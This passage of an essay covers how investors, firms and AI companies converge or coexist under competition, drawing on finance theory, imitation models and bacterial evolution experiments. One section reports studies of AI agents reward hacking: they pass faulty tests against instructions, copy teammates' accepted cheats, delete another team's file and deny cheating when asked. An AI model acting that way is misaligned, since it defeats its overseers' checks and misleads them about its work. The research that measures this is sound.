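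Some owners may not survive even if all of them eventually learn the truth. Blume and Easley compare equally patient owners who update their beliefs correctly but start with different numbers of unknowns to estimate. Those with fewer unknowns learn faster and drive out the others. The disadvantage of having more to learn grows only with the logarithm of time, so a constant difference in patience would eventually outweigh it. Still, among equally patient owners, one who happened to start with a narrow theory that was right would gain on one who considered more possibilities.

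### Markets where the theorem fails

Accurate owners can lose if they have no way to bet against a rival's mistake. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset that doubles in value every period. One buyer knows this, while another believes it triples. The optimist expects a better return, so he saves more to buy the asset. The accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from 50 percent at date 1 to 2.5 percent at date 10. The accurate buyer could profit from the mistake if this market had contracts that paid only when the optimist was wrong. Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay study another incomplete market, with only money and one risky asset, and find that a patient owner with correct beliefs can disappear from it. Real owners face similar gaps, since they can't readily bet against a private company whose shares don't trade.

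A well-known argument that inaccurate investors can survive is less convincing. In 1991, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued that overconfident investors could thrive as a group, because they take more risk and a lucky few grow very rich. Blume and Easley reply that this holds only if there are infinitely many investors. With any finite number, each investor's luck eventually runs out, so the whole group disappears. Among the 500 risky firms, the few survivors should hold most of the wealth after 100 years, but after about 200 years only one is likely to be left, and it will fail too.

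The 2006 theorem assumes a limit on total resources. If the economy keeps growing, the payoff function again affects who survives. Blume and Easley show this for a common family of payoff functions, in which the benefit of spending an amount *c* is c<sup>d</sup>/d, with *d* below 1. The lower *d* is, the faster extra spending loses its value. In an economy that grows by a fraction *g* a year, the survival index gains the term d × log(1 + g). With growth of 3 percent, an owner with *d* near 0 has an advantage of 0.03 a year over one with *d* at −1, which more than offsets the disadvantage of betting 50:50 when the odds are 60:40.

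Economists usually describe *d* as an attitude to risk, but Blume and Easley point out that it has the same effect without any risk. An owner that expects to be richer later, and values extra spending much less once it is rich, prefers to spend more now. So selection in a growing economy depends partly on owners' values. An owner that values a thousandth hospital far less than the first has more reason to spend early than one that values each new hospital almost as much as the last.

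*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) also found that survival in a growing economy depends on attitudes to risk as well as on patience and accuracy. Even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently wrong beliefs to dominate. When all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually lose, but with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". In the betting market, this is because small errors reduce growth only slightly. An owner who believes the odds are 58:42 when they are 60:40 falls behind a Kelly bettor by about 0.08 percent a round on average. If the two start with equal wealth, the mistaken owner typically takes about 5,600 rounds to fall to a 1 percent share. That is longer than any state has lasted if a round takes a year, but only about 22 years if the owners' AI systems place a new bet every trading day.

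Standard payoff functions use one number for both how much an owner dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven spending over time. *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences* (Borovička, 2020) gives each attitude its own number. For a wide range of plausible values, owners with different beliefs can then coexist permanently, or the less accurate one can end up with the wealth.

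QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a set of lecture notes, explains the result by considering an owner whose share of wealth is almost zero. An optimist holds more of the risky asset, which earns a higher average return but makes the optimist's wealth fluctuate more, and this slows its long-run growth. Expecting high returns can also make an optimist save more. Both owners survive if each one's wealth grows faster than the other's when its own share is close to zero. This is possible only if γ, which measures dislike of risk, is larger than ρ, which measures dislike of uneven spending. Under standard preferences the two are equal, so one owner ends up with the wealth.

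Under the lecture notes' formulas, an owner with mistaken beliefs can end up with all the wealth. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and two owners both have γ = 5 and ρ = 2/3. If one has correct beliefs and the other overestimates annual growth by 0.2 percentage points, the optimist eventually holds everything. If the optimist overestimates growth by 0.4 points, both survive. When the optimist is rich, the larger mistake hurts it more than the smaller one would, because prices then reflect its optimism and the accurate owner can profit from them.

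### Strategies that survive against any rival

The 2006 theorem compares owners by their preferences. Another group of economists looks for strategies that guarantee survival whatever rivals do. Chen (2024), in *Evolutionary Finance*, reviews this work. An investor survives in this sense if their share of total wealth always stays above some positive level. In the models, each asset lasts one period, and prices depend on how much money all the investors put into the assets.

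An investor can guarantee its survival in this market by following a version of the Kelly rule, which divides its money among assets in proportion to the share of total payoffs each is expected to produce. If data centres are expected to produce 70 percent of next year's payoffs and farmland 30 percent, the investor puts 70 percent of its money into data centres and 30 percent into farmland, whatever they cost. The rule works even against rivals who respond to everything the investor does. Chen describes an extension in which rivals can also sell assets they don't own.

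*Relative growth optimal strategies in an asset market game* (2019) similarly shows that, under the best strategy, the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth share never falls from one round to the next, regardless of what the others do. If all investors use this strategy and want to maximize their expected share, none gains by abandoning it alone. *A continuous-time asset market game with short-lived assets* (2020) extends the analysis to investors who trade continuously. If one of them uses the best strategy, the wealth shares of all investors with essentially different strategies shrink to zero.

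Zhitlukhin (2021), in *Capital growth and survival strategies in a market with endogenous prices*, describes how to construct such a strategy. The investor assumes that its own purchases alone determine prices, then works out how to grow its wealth fastest at those imaginary prices, ignoring the actual ones. If the investor came to own nearly everything, the imaginary prices would be close to the actual ones.

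These theorems strongly support the convergence of strategies. Zhitlukhin proves that every other strategy that guarantees survival ends up close to this one. Chen reports the same for strategies that respond to events but not to what rivals have done. Owners who insisted on guaranteed survival would therefore end up with nearly identical portfolios, wherever they started. However, the models in Chen's review assume everyone reinvests everything, so the guarantee does not apply to the welfare owner. Survival also means only keeping some positive share of the wealth, which could be very small.

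The refusing owner can't follow the rule exactly because it won't buy some assets, but at the prices that Kelly investors set, this slows its growth only slightly. Imagine that weapons companies produce 20 percent of all payoffs in half of the years and nothing in the other half. A Kelly investor puts 10 percent of its money into them. A small refusing owner buys only the other assets, so its wealth relative to the Kelly investor's is multiplied by 0.89 in a good year for weapons and by 1.11 in a bad one. On average, its growth is about 0.6 percentage points a year lower, entirely because its investments are less diversified. Over 200 years, its relative wealth typically falls by about 70 percent. If weapons produced the same share of payoffs every year, refusing to buy them would not slow its growth at these prices.

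In the Overcoming Bias blog post *Dreamtime Finance*, the economist Robin Hanson notes that even if a simple rule guarantees survival, a century of large financial markets has not been nearly long enough for investors who follow it to own most of the world. Some successful investors are said to use methods close to Kelly's. Hanson thinks the main obstacle is that funds cannot or will not keep reinvesting most of their gains. Courts, for example, refuse to enforce many trusts designed to accumulate money long after their founders die. Hanson expects near-Kelly funds to dominate eventually unless the world coordinates to prevent it.

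### Saving after full automation

AI could remove some of these obstacles. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) considers an economy in which machines can do all the work. At present, a rich family that builds more factories also needs workers to run them. This raises wages and lowers the return on further factories, much as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. Trammell and Patel argue that this has kept saving alone from increasing inequality indefinitely. Once robots can run the factories, extra machines remain useful, and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

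Earlier, *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) had argued that automation increases inequality by raising income from capital as well as by rewarding skilled workers. In the extreme case that Trammell and Patel consider, inequality would stabilize only if everybody saved the same fraction, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and avoided sudden losses. They suggest that even then the Gini coefficient for income, which is 0 when everybody has the same income and 1 when one person has it all, might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

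Without those conditions, Trammell and Patel expect nearly all wealth to go to those who start out richest, save the most, invest in a Kelly-like way and can commit to keep doing so. Saving and Kelly-like investment also decide the winner in Blume and Easley's betting market. Superior investment skill no longer matters, because anyone with the same budget could buy equally good AI advice.

Starting wealth would not matter in the long run if all owners earned the same return. An owner ten times as rich as its rival would lose its lead in about 114 years if it spent 2 percent of its wealth a year and the rival spent nothing. But the rich often earn more. Small investors usually can't buy shares in private companies, which held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 percent today. If the richer owner's size raised its return by a little over 2 percentage points, the extra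 return would cover all its spending, and it would keep its lead permanently. An early advantage could then protect an owner with expensive values from a more frugal competitor.

Commitment matters because one generation of heirs, or one new chief executive, can spend what earlier ones saved. Trammell and Patel expect more use of trusts that limit what heirs can spend, and think it may be much easier to bind an AI system to a policy than to bind a person. A charitable foundation could also benefit from committing to spend slowly. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, which Trammell and Patel call close to meaningless if returns are many times higher. The rule would then barely slow a foundation's growth, but it would still reduce its share of wealth. A foundation that started with as much wealth as an owner who spent nothing would hold only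 7 percent of their combined wealth after 50 years, whatever return they both earned.

All of this depends on owners keeping control of their property. Wars, confiscation and theft have broken up many fortunes, and Trammell and Patel assume that AI might make such shocks rarer. A reader argues in a comment below the essay that AI systems, with better information than people, would end up owning the capital. The assumption that AI is perfectly obedient rules this out, but a government or a stronger rival could still seize an owner's wealth.

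Governments could also stop the concentration deliberately. Trammell and Patel favour a high and progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries because capital could otherwise move to wherever the tax is lowest. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) discusses two of their claims, that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that such a tax is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The first claim matters for owners too, since a spender could use income from work to rebuild its wealth.

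Trammell and Patel also propose making everybody spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. If the other two owners in the original 200-year example had to give up as much growth through spending as the welfare owner does, the growth and welfare owners would each end up with 46 percent of the wealth. The refusing owner would hold 7 percent, because the rule would not replace the income from the business it refuses.

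## Copying among firms, AI companies and AI agents

In Blume and Easley's betting market, competitors become alike only as money moves away from the losers. Copying can make them alike faster, without any of them failing. An owner sees that a rival is doing well, infers why, and adopts the method responsible. But the rival may hide its methods, the owner may credit the wrong one, and staff may not keep using a new method after learning it.

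### Imitating the most profitable rival

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models a market in which several firms make the same product at the same cost. From time to time, each firm looks at everyone's output and profit and copies the output of whichever firm earned the most. Very rarely, a firm tries a different output at random. In the long run, the firms spend nearly all their time at the competitive, or Walrasian, outcome, where the price equals the cost of making one more unit.

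The earlier example of two firms, with a unit cost of 10 dollars and a price of 100 minus combined output, shows why. Suppose each firm starts with an output of 22.5, which maximizes their combined profit. In the table, firm A experiments and firm B copies A whenever A earns more. The profits shown leave out fixed costs.

| Both produce | A tries | Price | A earns | B earns | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
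| 22.5 | 30 | 47.5 | 1,125 | 844 | B copies A |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 800 | 600 | B copies A |
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 225 | 200 | B copies A |
| 45 | 50 | 5 | −250 | −225 | A returns to 45 |
| 45 | 40 | 15 | 200 | 225 | A returns to 45 |

Each round of copying lowers both firms' profits, until they earn nothing when each produces 45. B sees that A produces more and earns more, but overlooks that A's extra output has lowered the price for both of them. A firm that watched its own profit would stop at 30, because going to 40 lowers A's profit too. Schaffer's firms outproduce each other to survive, while Vega-Redondo's face no such threat but reach the same outcome because they draw the wrong conclusion from a rival's higher profit.

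The result depends on whom a firm copies. Karl Schlag's model of imitation predicts an output of 30 each for the same kind of market if firms copy their counterparts in other markets, who face different rivals, because a firm then no longer mistakes the harm it does to its own rivals for success. But competitors for the same resources usually watch each other. Schipper's *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2001) extends Vega-Redondo's result to other contests, including the use of shared resources and spending to win a prize. Fishers who copy the one who fishes hardest may overfish a lake, and owners who copy the one who buys the most chips may all overspend.

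*Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that if the firms' costs differ even slightly, they will spend some of their time at every possible shared output. Suppose A's cost falls to 9 dollars and both firms produce 45. If A cuts its output to 44, the price rises to 11, and A earns 88 dollars while B earns 45. B attributes A's higher profit to the cut and copies it, though most of the difference comes from A's lower cost. Output can therefore drift down as well as up, so the theory predicts that the firms will match each other's output but not what that output will be. When Apesteguia and colleagues ran the market with real people, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

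People do not imitate forever, either. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had small groups play such a market for 1,200 rounds, seeing only everyone's outputs and profits. Within about 50 rounds, imitation had pushed prices close to cost. Later the players learned to produce less, and by the end they earned nearly as much as a cartel would. Stopping after 50 rounds would have led to the opposite conclusion. AI systems that changed their prices every minute would play 1,200 rounds in 20 hours.

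### Copying for legitimacy and security

Organizations also copy each other when profit gives them little guidance. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) describes three mechanisms that make organizations in the same field similar, whether they are schools, hospitals or companies. In coercive isomorphism, an organization adopts a form because a government or funder expects it. In mimetic isomorphism, an organization that is unsure what to do copies one that seems successful. In normative isomorphism, members of a profession take similar courses and carry the same ideas about how to run things from one employer to another.

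DiMaggio and Powell illustrate mimicry with Japan's government, which in the late nineteenth century sent officials to study the courts, army and police in France, the navy and post in Britain, and banking in the United States. They argue that all three mechanisms can operate without any evidence that the new form makes an organization more efficient. Strategies can therefore converge while performance stays the same or gets worse. A growth-minded owner may set up an ethics board because its customers expect one, and the welfare owner because it cares about ethics.

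The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made a similar claim about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States that fall behind in military methods risk defeat, so competition produces "a tendency toward the sameness of the competitors". After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the other major continental European powers and Japan copied its military staff system. Waltz also cites the Bolsheviks, who at first scorned diplomatic convention but were following it within a few years. They remained communists, so even in Waltz's example convergence of strategy did not bring convergence of values.

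Britain and the United States did not copy the Prussian staff at the time. Waltz explains that they stood outside the immediate arena of competition. This is plausible for two countries protected by sea, but the claim is hard to test unless we can say beforehand who is in the arena. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) gives another explanation, that some innovations cost too much or require too much reorganization for most states to adopt. Few navies ever built aircraft carriers, though everyone could see what carriers did in the Second World War. A state that cannot copy an innovation can ally itself with one that has it. The same applies to the most capable AI models because they are so expensive to train, and an owner without its own model may rent a rival's.

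### Practices that rivals did not copy

Firms in the same industry differ widely in productivity, which suggests that they don't readily copy whatever works. In *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* (2004), Chad Syverson found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. This gap stays wide even though the same plants do not stay on top. According to Syverson's later review, *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 percent of its lead from one year to the next.

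Such figures cannot show whether the weaker plants could have used the better plants' methods. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), a randomized trial among cotton weaving firms near Mumbai. The 17 firms were sizeable, averaging about 270 employees, but many did not record why cloth was defective, maintain machines on a schedule or keep track of their yarn. The researchers listed 38 such practices, all standard in factories elsewhere. At the start, the plants used roughly a quarter of them.

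Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in 14 plants belonging to 11 of the firms, then four months helping them adopt the practices. Six plants in the other six firms received only the diagnosis, as a comparison. Use of the 38 practices rose by about 38 percentage points in the treated plants and about 12 points in the comparison plants. Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. The sample is small, but random assignment makes it unlikely that the treated firms were better run to begin with.

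The owners had not made these gains earlier mainly because they lacked information. They had never heard of some of the practices and did not believe that others would be profitable. Several thought their quality was too good to need records of defects. Their quality was often good compared with other local plants but poor by international standards. A firm cannot learn a better method from its rivals if none of them has found it.

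In 2017 Bloom, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts returned to the plants for *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread from treated plants to others in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms, even after about eight years. Ownership seems to have mattered for copying, perhaps because a director can order a change in his own plants but not in a competitor's.

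Obedient AI systems could make copying easier at each step. They could search for better methods worldwide rather than only locally, and a system that runs the maintenance schedule keeps running it after a manager leaves. Owners might then become alike because they all took the same advice, even without observing one another.

### Language models with the same instructions

Whether different AI systems give the same advice can partly be tested. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models from OpenAI and Google in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Every model received the same instructions to maximize its total score and was told the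 probability, *p*, that the match would end after each round.

Whether always cooperating scores higher than always defecting depends on *p*, the chance that the game ends after each round. Against an opponent that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, a player can expect 3/p points from always cooperating and 5 + (1 − p)/p from always defecting. Cooperating therefore scores higher when *p* is 25 percent (12 points to 8) but lower when *p* is 75 percent (4 points to 5.3).

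Google's Gemini model cooperated in 77 percent of its moves when *p* was 25 percent and in 2 percent when *p* was 75 percent. OpenAI's model cooperated more at the higher *p*, in 96 percent of its moves compared with 87 percent. After each of a tournament's five phases, the successful strategies gained players from the others. In the tournament with the shortest matches, OpenAI's model had disappeared by the third phase, and Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16.

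Two owners who had the same goal and gave the same instructions could therefore have ended up with opposite strategies because they used models from different suppliers. The models were small and are now old, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The players also saw only their current match, so a losing model could not study and copy the winner.

Another tournament, with *p* at 10 percent, included a model from Anthropic. All three companies' models cooperated in 92 to 96 percent of their moves, but they reacted differently to betrayal. In the round after an opponent exploited them, Anthropic's model cooperated 63 percent of the time, OpenAI's 47 percent and Gemini 9 percent. Betrayals were rare enough that these differences hardly affected the totals. Owners who behave alike in peaceful times could also be following rules that would make them act differently in a conflict.

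In ordinary writing, models seem to resemble each other more. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. A Chinese model and an OpenAI model used several of the same phrases when describing the same range of iPhone cases.

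Some of this similarity comes from answering the same request, since any two metaphors about time share a topic and a form. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so the models do seem to repeat ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, four fifths of the metaphors compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and changing the prompt made answers more diverse. Nobody has yet measured how similar people's answers to the same requests are, so it is unclear whether the models are unusually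 alike.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from text that other models generated. In biological terms, shared data is closer to common ancestry than to convergence, and learning from a rival's output is a form of copying. Neither would mean that the models had independently discovered the best answer. A company also loses nothing by using the same metaphor as its rivals, so these results provide little evidence about whether models would recommend the same investments.

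### Agents that copy a cheat

AI agents that can read each other's work copy strategies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, in which an AI system passes an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the test and required them to report a task they could not complete.

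Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of teammates' submitted code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheating agent had written its own code, so the agents had learned the method rather than just copying the text.

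The agents could have learned from the record that cheating works or that it is allowed. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. In one comparison, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34 percent of the agents who then saw the rejected code still cheated. Approval therefore matters, but many agents needed only a working example to cheat.

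The habit was less durable than these figures suggest. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39 percent against 32 percent. Models also differed in how readily they copied. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for OpenAI's older gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Other experiments may rank the models differently, since Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

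The three owners could converge this way without any of them choosing to. Even if the refusing owner forbade a practice, its agents could still pick it up from code that a rival's agents had published. Assuming perfect intent alignment rules this out. But Vaid's agents had clear instructions, and most stopped following the rule after seeing someone else profit from breaking it.

For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan tested how often 20 AI models cheat in 25 scenarios when they have no teammate to copy. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven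 models with the lowest rates. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had rates of 8.0 and 18.6 percent, so a company's aims cannot explain the whole spread.

An earlier British test found a much narrower range. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating rates ranged from 7.8 to 14.1 percent (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The range may be narrow because the institute tested only the two companies that later did best in Gray Swan's ranking.

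Vaid's and Gray Swan's results are compatible because agents can adopt a teammate's trick within minutes, while the differences between models come from training, which rivals cannot easily observe. Gray Swan's figures show that the models had not converged by late 2026, but finding out whether they are getting closer would take repeated tests over several years.

### Corporate forms and release practices of AI companies

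The leading AI companies began with different aims and legal forms. OpenAI announced itself in 2015 as a nonprofit that would not need to earn a financial return and would encourage its researchers to publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk's xAI registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023.

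OpenAI has since moved towards Anthropic's form. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm that capped investors' returns, and in 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit. In *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission* (2024), the company explained that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors on this scale wanted conventional shares. This pressure from investors resembles DiMaggio and Powell's coercive mechanism. A few months later, OpenAI also said that public benefit corporations had become standard among its competitors, naming Anthropic and xAI. CNBC later reported that xAI had already given up its benefit status by then.

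OpenAI may not have been imitating Anthropic. Any company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars deals with the same investors, so OpenAI might have chosen the same form even if Anthropic had never existed. The companies also still differ in how they are controlled. Anthropic gave a trust whose members own no shares in the company the power to choose a majority of its directors, while Google DeepMind remains a division of an ordinary listed company.

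OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar release practices from opposite directions. OpenAI at first favoured openness, but its technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety. Anthropic was more cautious from the start. According to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 but held it back for safety research, and released it only once the gap to other public models had narrowed. Both companies now sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. By contrast, Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their leading models for anyone to use, which helps newcomers attract users.

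The companies' safety documents have converged the most. Anthropic published a policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that the South Korean and British governments hosted in Seoul. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of these companies founded, describes core components that such policies share. Political pressure, imitation and a shared profession all contributed, and it is hard to say which mattered most.

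The companies also publish a long report with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI that improves itself, which Anthropic's and Google's policies also cover. The models are far less alike than the documents. OpenAI and Google have committed themselves to managing severe risks in much the same terms, yet their models sit at opposite ends of Gray Swan's ranking. Neither company has broken a promise, because the policies are mainly about catastrophes rather than everyday cheating. Rivals can imitate a published policy more easily than the training that makes a model honest, which is mostly secret.

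## Why several strategies can last

Secrecy helps keep rivals different, but even an owner who could copy the leader perfectly might do better not to. A strategy's success can depend on how many others use it, which is called frequency dependence. If a strategy becomes less successful as it spreads, competitors who do something else can survive alongside it. If its success instead grows with use, a small early lead can decide which strategy takes over, and markets that began alike may settle on different ones.

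### Hawks and doves

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals so often settle disputes without serious injury. The simplest game that grew out of their work has two strategies, hawk and dove. Two animals meet over food worth 2 points. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured hawk loses 4 points. A dove threatens but retreats if the other attacks. Two doves share the food and get 1 point each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 points and the dove gets nothing. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, which averages −1.

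If a fraction *h* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are

hawk: −h + 2(1 − h) = 2 − 3h

dove: 1 − h

When 10 percent of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 1.7 and a dove 0.9, so hawks spread. At 90 percent, a hawk averages −0.7 and a dove 0.1, so doves spread. The two payoffs are equal when half the population are hawks, and selection pushes the population back to that point from either side. Everybody then averages 0.5, half of what they would get if all were doves. An all-dove population can't last, though, because a single hawk in it would average almost 2.

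Two kinds of behaviour persist in this result, but the competitors themselves may all be alike. The payoffs would be the same if every animal played hawk half the time at random. Owners in a similar contest could all follow the same rule, such as tossing a coin to decide whether to start a price war.

The even split also requires a large population. A hawk never fights itself, so in a small group it meets fewer hawks than a dove does. If ten competitors meet each other equally often, hawks and doves do equally well only when six of the ten are hawks. With three competitors, hawks do better than doves in every mixture. A lone hawk averages 2 while the doves average 0.5, and two hawks average 0.5 while the dove gets nothing. Still, that dove would do worse as a hawk, since all three would then average −1. An owner who cared about its own returns would stay a dove, while one who cared only about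 keeping up with the others would fight. Frequency dependence therefore protects peaceful owners less reliably when there are few competitors.

### Two lineages in one flask

*The dynamics of molecular evolution over 60,000 generations* (Good, McDonald and colleagues, 2017) sequenced Lenski's twelve populations at 500-generation intervals and found lineages coexisting for long periods in most of them, even though well-shaken flasks should leave little room for a second strategy. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports coexistence in nine of the twelve.

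Most of this evidence comes from DNA. In some populations, mutations kept spreading through one lineage for more than 10,000 generations without taking over the whole flask. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* argues that competition between helpful mutations can hardly explain such long coexistence, and that the lineages probably affect each other's food or surroundings. However, N'Guessan and colleagues note that nobody has seen coexistence in laboratory evolution experiments with budding yeast in standard media.

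Researchers know most about the population Ara−2, which split after about 6,000 generations into two types, L and S, named for their large and small colonies. L grows about 20 percent faster on glucose. S survives better after the glucose runs out, and it eats acetate, which bacteria release as waste when they grow fast.

Why has no single type evolved that does both jobs well? Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023), in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, give two reasons. Fermenting sugar takes less protein for the same amount of energy, so it allows faster growth, but it produces acetate. And a cell that grows fast on glucose takes longer to switch to acetate, because it has to run part of its metabolism backwards. The shortest possible delay is

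delay = β / (λ<sub>C</sub> − λ)

where λ is the growth rate on glucose, λ<sub>C</sub> is the rate at which switching becomes impossible, and β is a constant. If β and λ<sub>C</sub> were both 1, a cell growing at a rate of 0.5 an hour would need two hours to switch, and one growing at 0.9 would need ten. When L is common, it leaves plenty of acetate and S gains. When L is rare, there is less acetate and L gains.

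Mukherjee and colleagues mixed the two types at ratios of 10 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 10, and in every mixture the two were coexisting stably within days. L disappeared when they added a lot of acetate to the medium, because S no longer depended on L for it. L also disappeared when they replaced the glucose with glycerol, which the bacteria consume without releasing acetate.

Each of 10,000 simulations started from random growth rates and covered 50,000 days of evolution. Whenever one type died out, a new random type entered. The simulations kept ending with the same pair, one type growing almost as fast as possible and the other considerably slower. The pair of strategies was therefore predictable, even though the two competitors in a flask never became alike. But the two trade-offs were fixed in the simulations, and a type that escaped either one might replace both competitors.

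If one type disappears, the other can evolve a replacement. *Rediversification following ecotype isolation reveals hidden adaptive potential* (Ascensao, Denk and colleagues, 2024) reports that one type, when kept on its own, consistently split into two again. The new type grew much like the lost one but behaved differently once the food had run out. Owners can have a similar relationship. One might always buy the newest computer chips and sell its old ones, while another runs cheaper services on second-hand chips. Neither would gain by copying the other completely, and if the second went bankrupt, somebody else would probably start a similar business.

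### How long coexistence lasts

Frequency dependence often slows the spread of the fitter competitor without preventing the other from dying out. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) tested strains carrying one or two helpful mutations from the early generations of Lenski's experiment. They mixed pairs of strains at starting shares of about 1, 20, 80 and 99 percent. In about 80 percent of the pairs, one strain's advantage over the other depended on how common it was, and usually the advantage shrank as the strain spread.

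Part of the reason is that a fast-growing majority finishes the food sooner. Suppose the ancestor grows at a rate of 1.0 an hour and a mutant at 1.1, and the food lasts until the majority has multiplied 100-fold. If the ancestor is the majority, the food lasts 4.6 hours, and the mutant's numbers relative to the ancestor's rise by 58 percent. If the mutant is the majority, the food lasts 4.2 hours and the rise is 52 percent. The mutant gains in both cases, but stable coexistence requires the advantage to reverse, so that each strain gains when it is rare. Ascensao and colleagues found this potential in at least two pairs. An owner whose rivals crowd into one profitable business may likewise lose more slowly, but will still lose unless crowding makes that business worse than the owner's.

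Accidents can also end a stable coexistence. The bacteria that couldn't eat citrate lived alongside the citrate eaters, partly on substances the citrate eaters released, but eventually died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, expected to find that a better citrate eater had driven them out. They replayed 500 generations of evolution 20 times from a sample frozen within 500 generations of the extinction, and 20 times from an earlier one. The bacteria that couldn't eat citrate survived all 40 replays, and could reinvade the population they had vanished from. They should have numbered in the thousands even at the daily transfers, too many to disappear by ordinary chance, so Turner and colleagues infer that something had briefly disturbed the experiment.

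A lasting change in conditions is a more general threat to coexistence. *Beware batch culture* describes simulated bacteria that evolved to coexist under a cycle of plenty and hunger like the one in Lenski's flasks. After the food supply was made constant, the two types coexisted for hundreds of generations until a new variant took over and eliminated the diversity. Two strategies can therefore be stable against each other and still lose to one that evolves later. Similarly, two owners who had divided a market for decades could lose it to someone who found a way to do both jobs at once.

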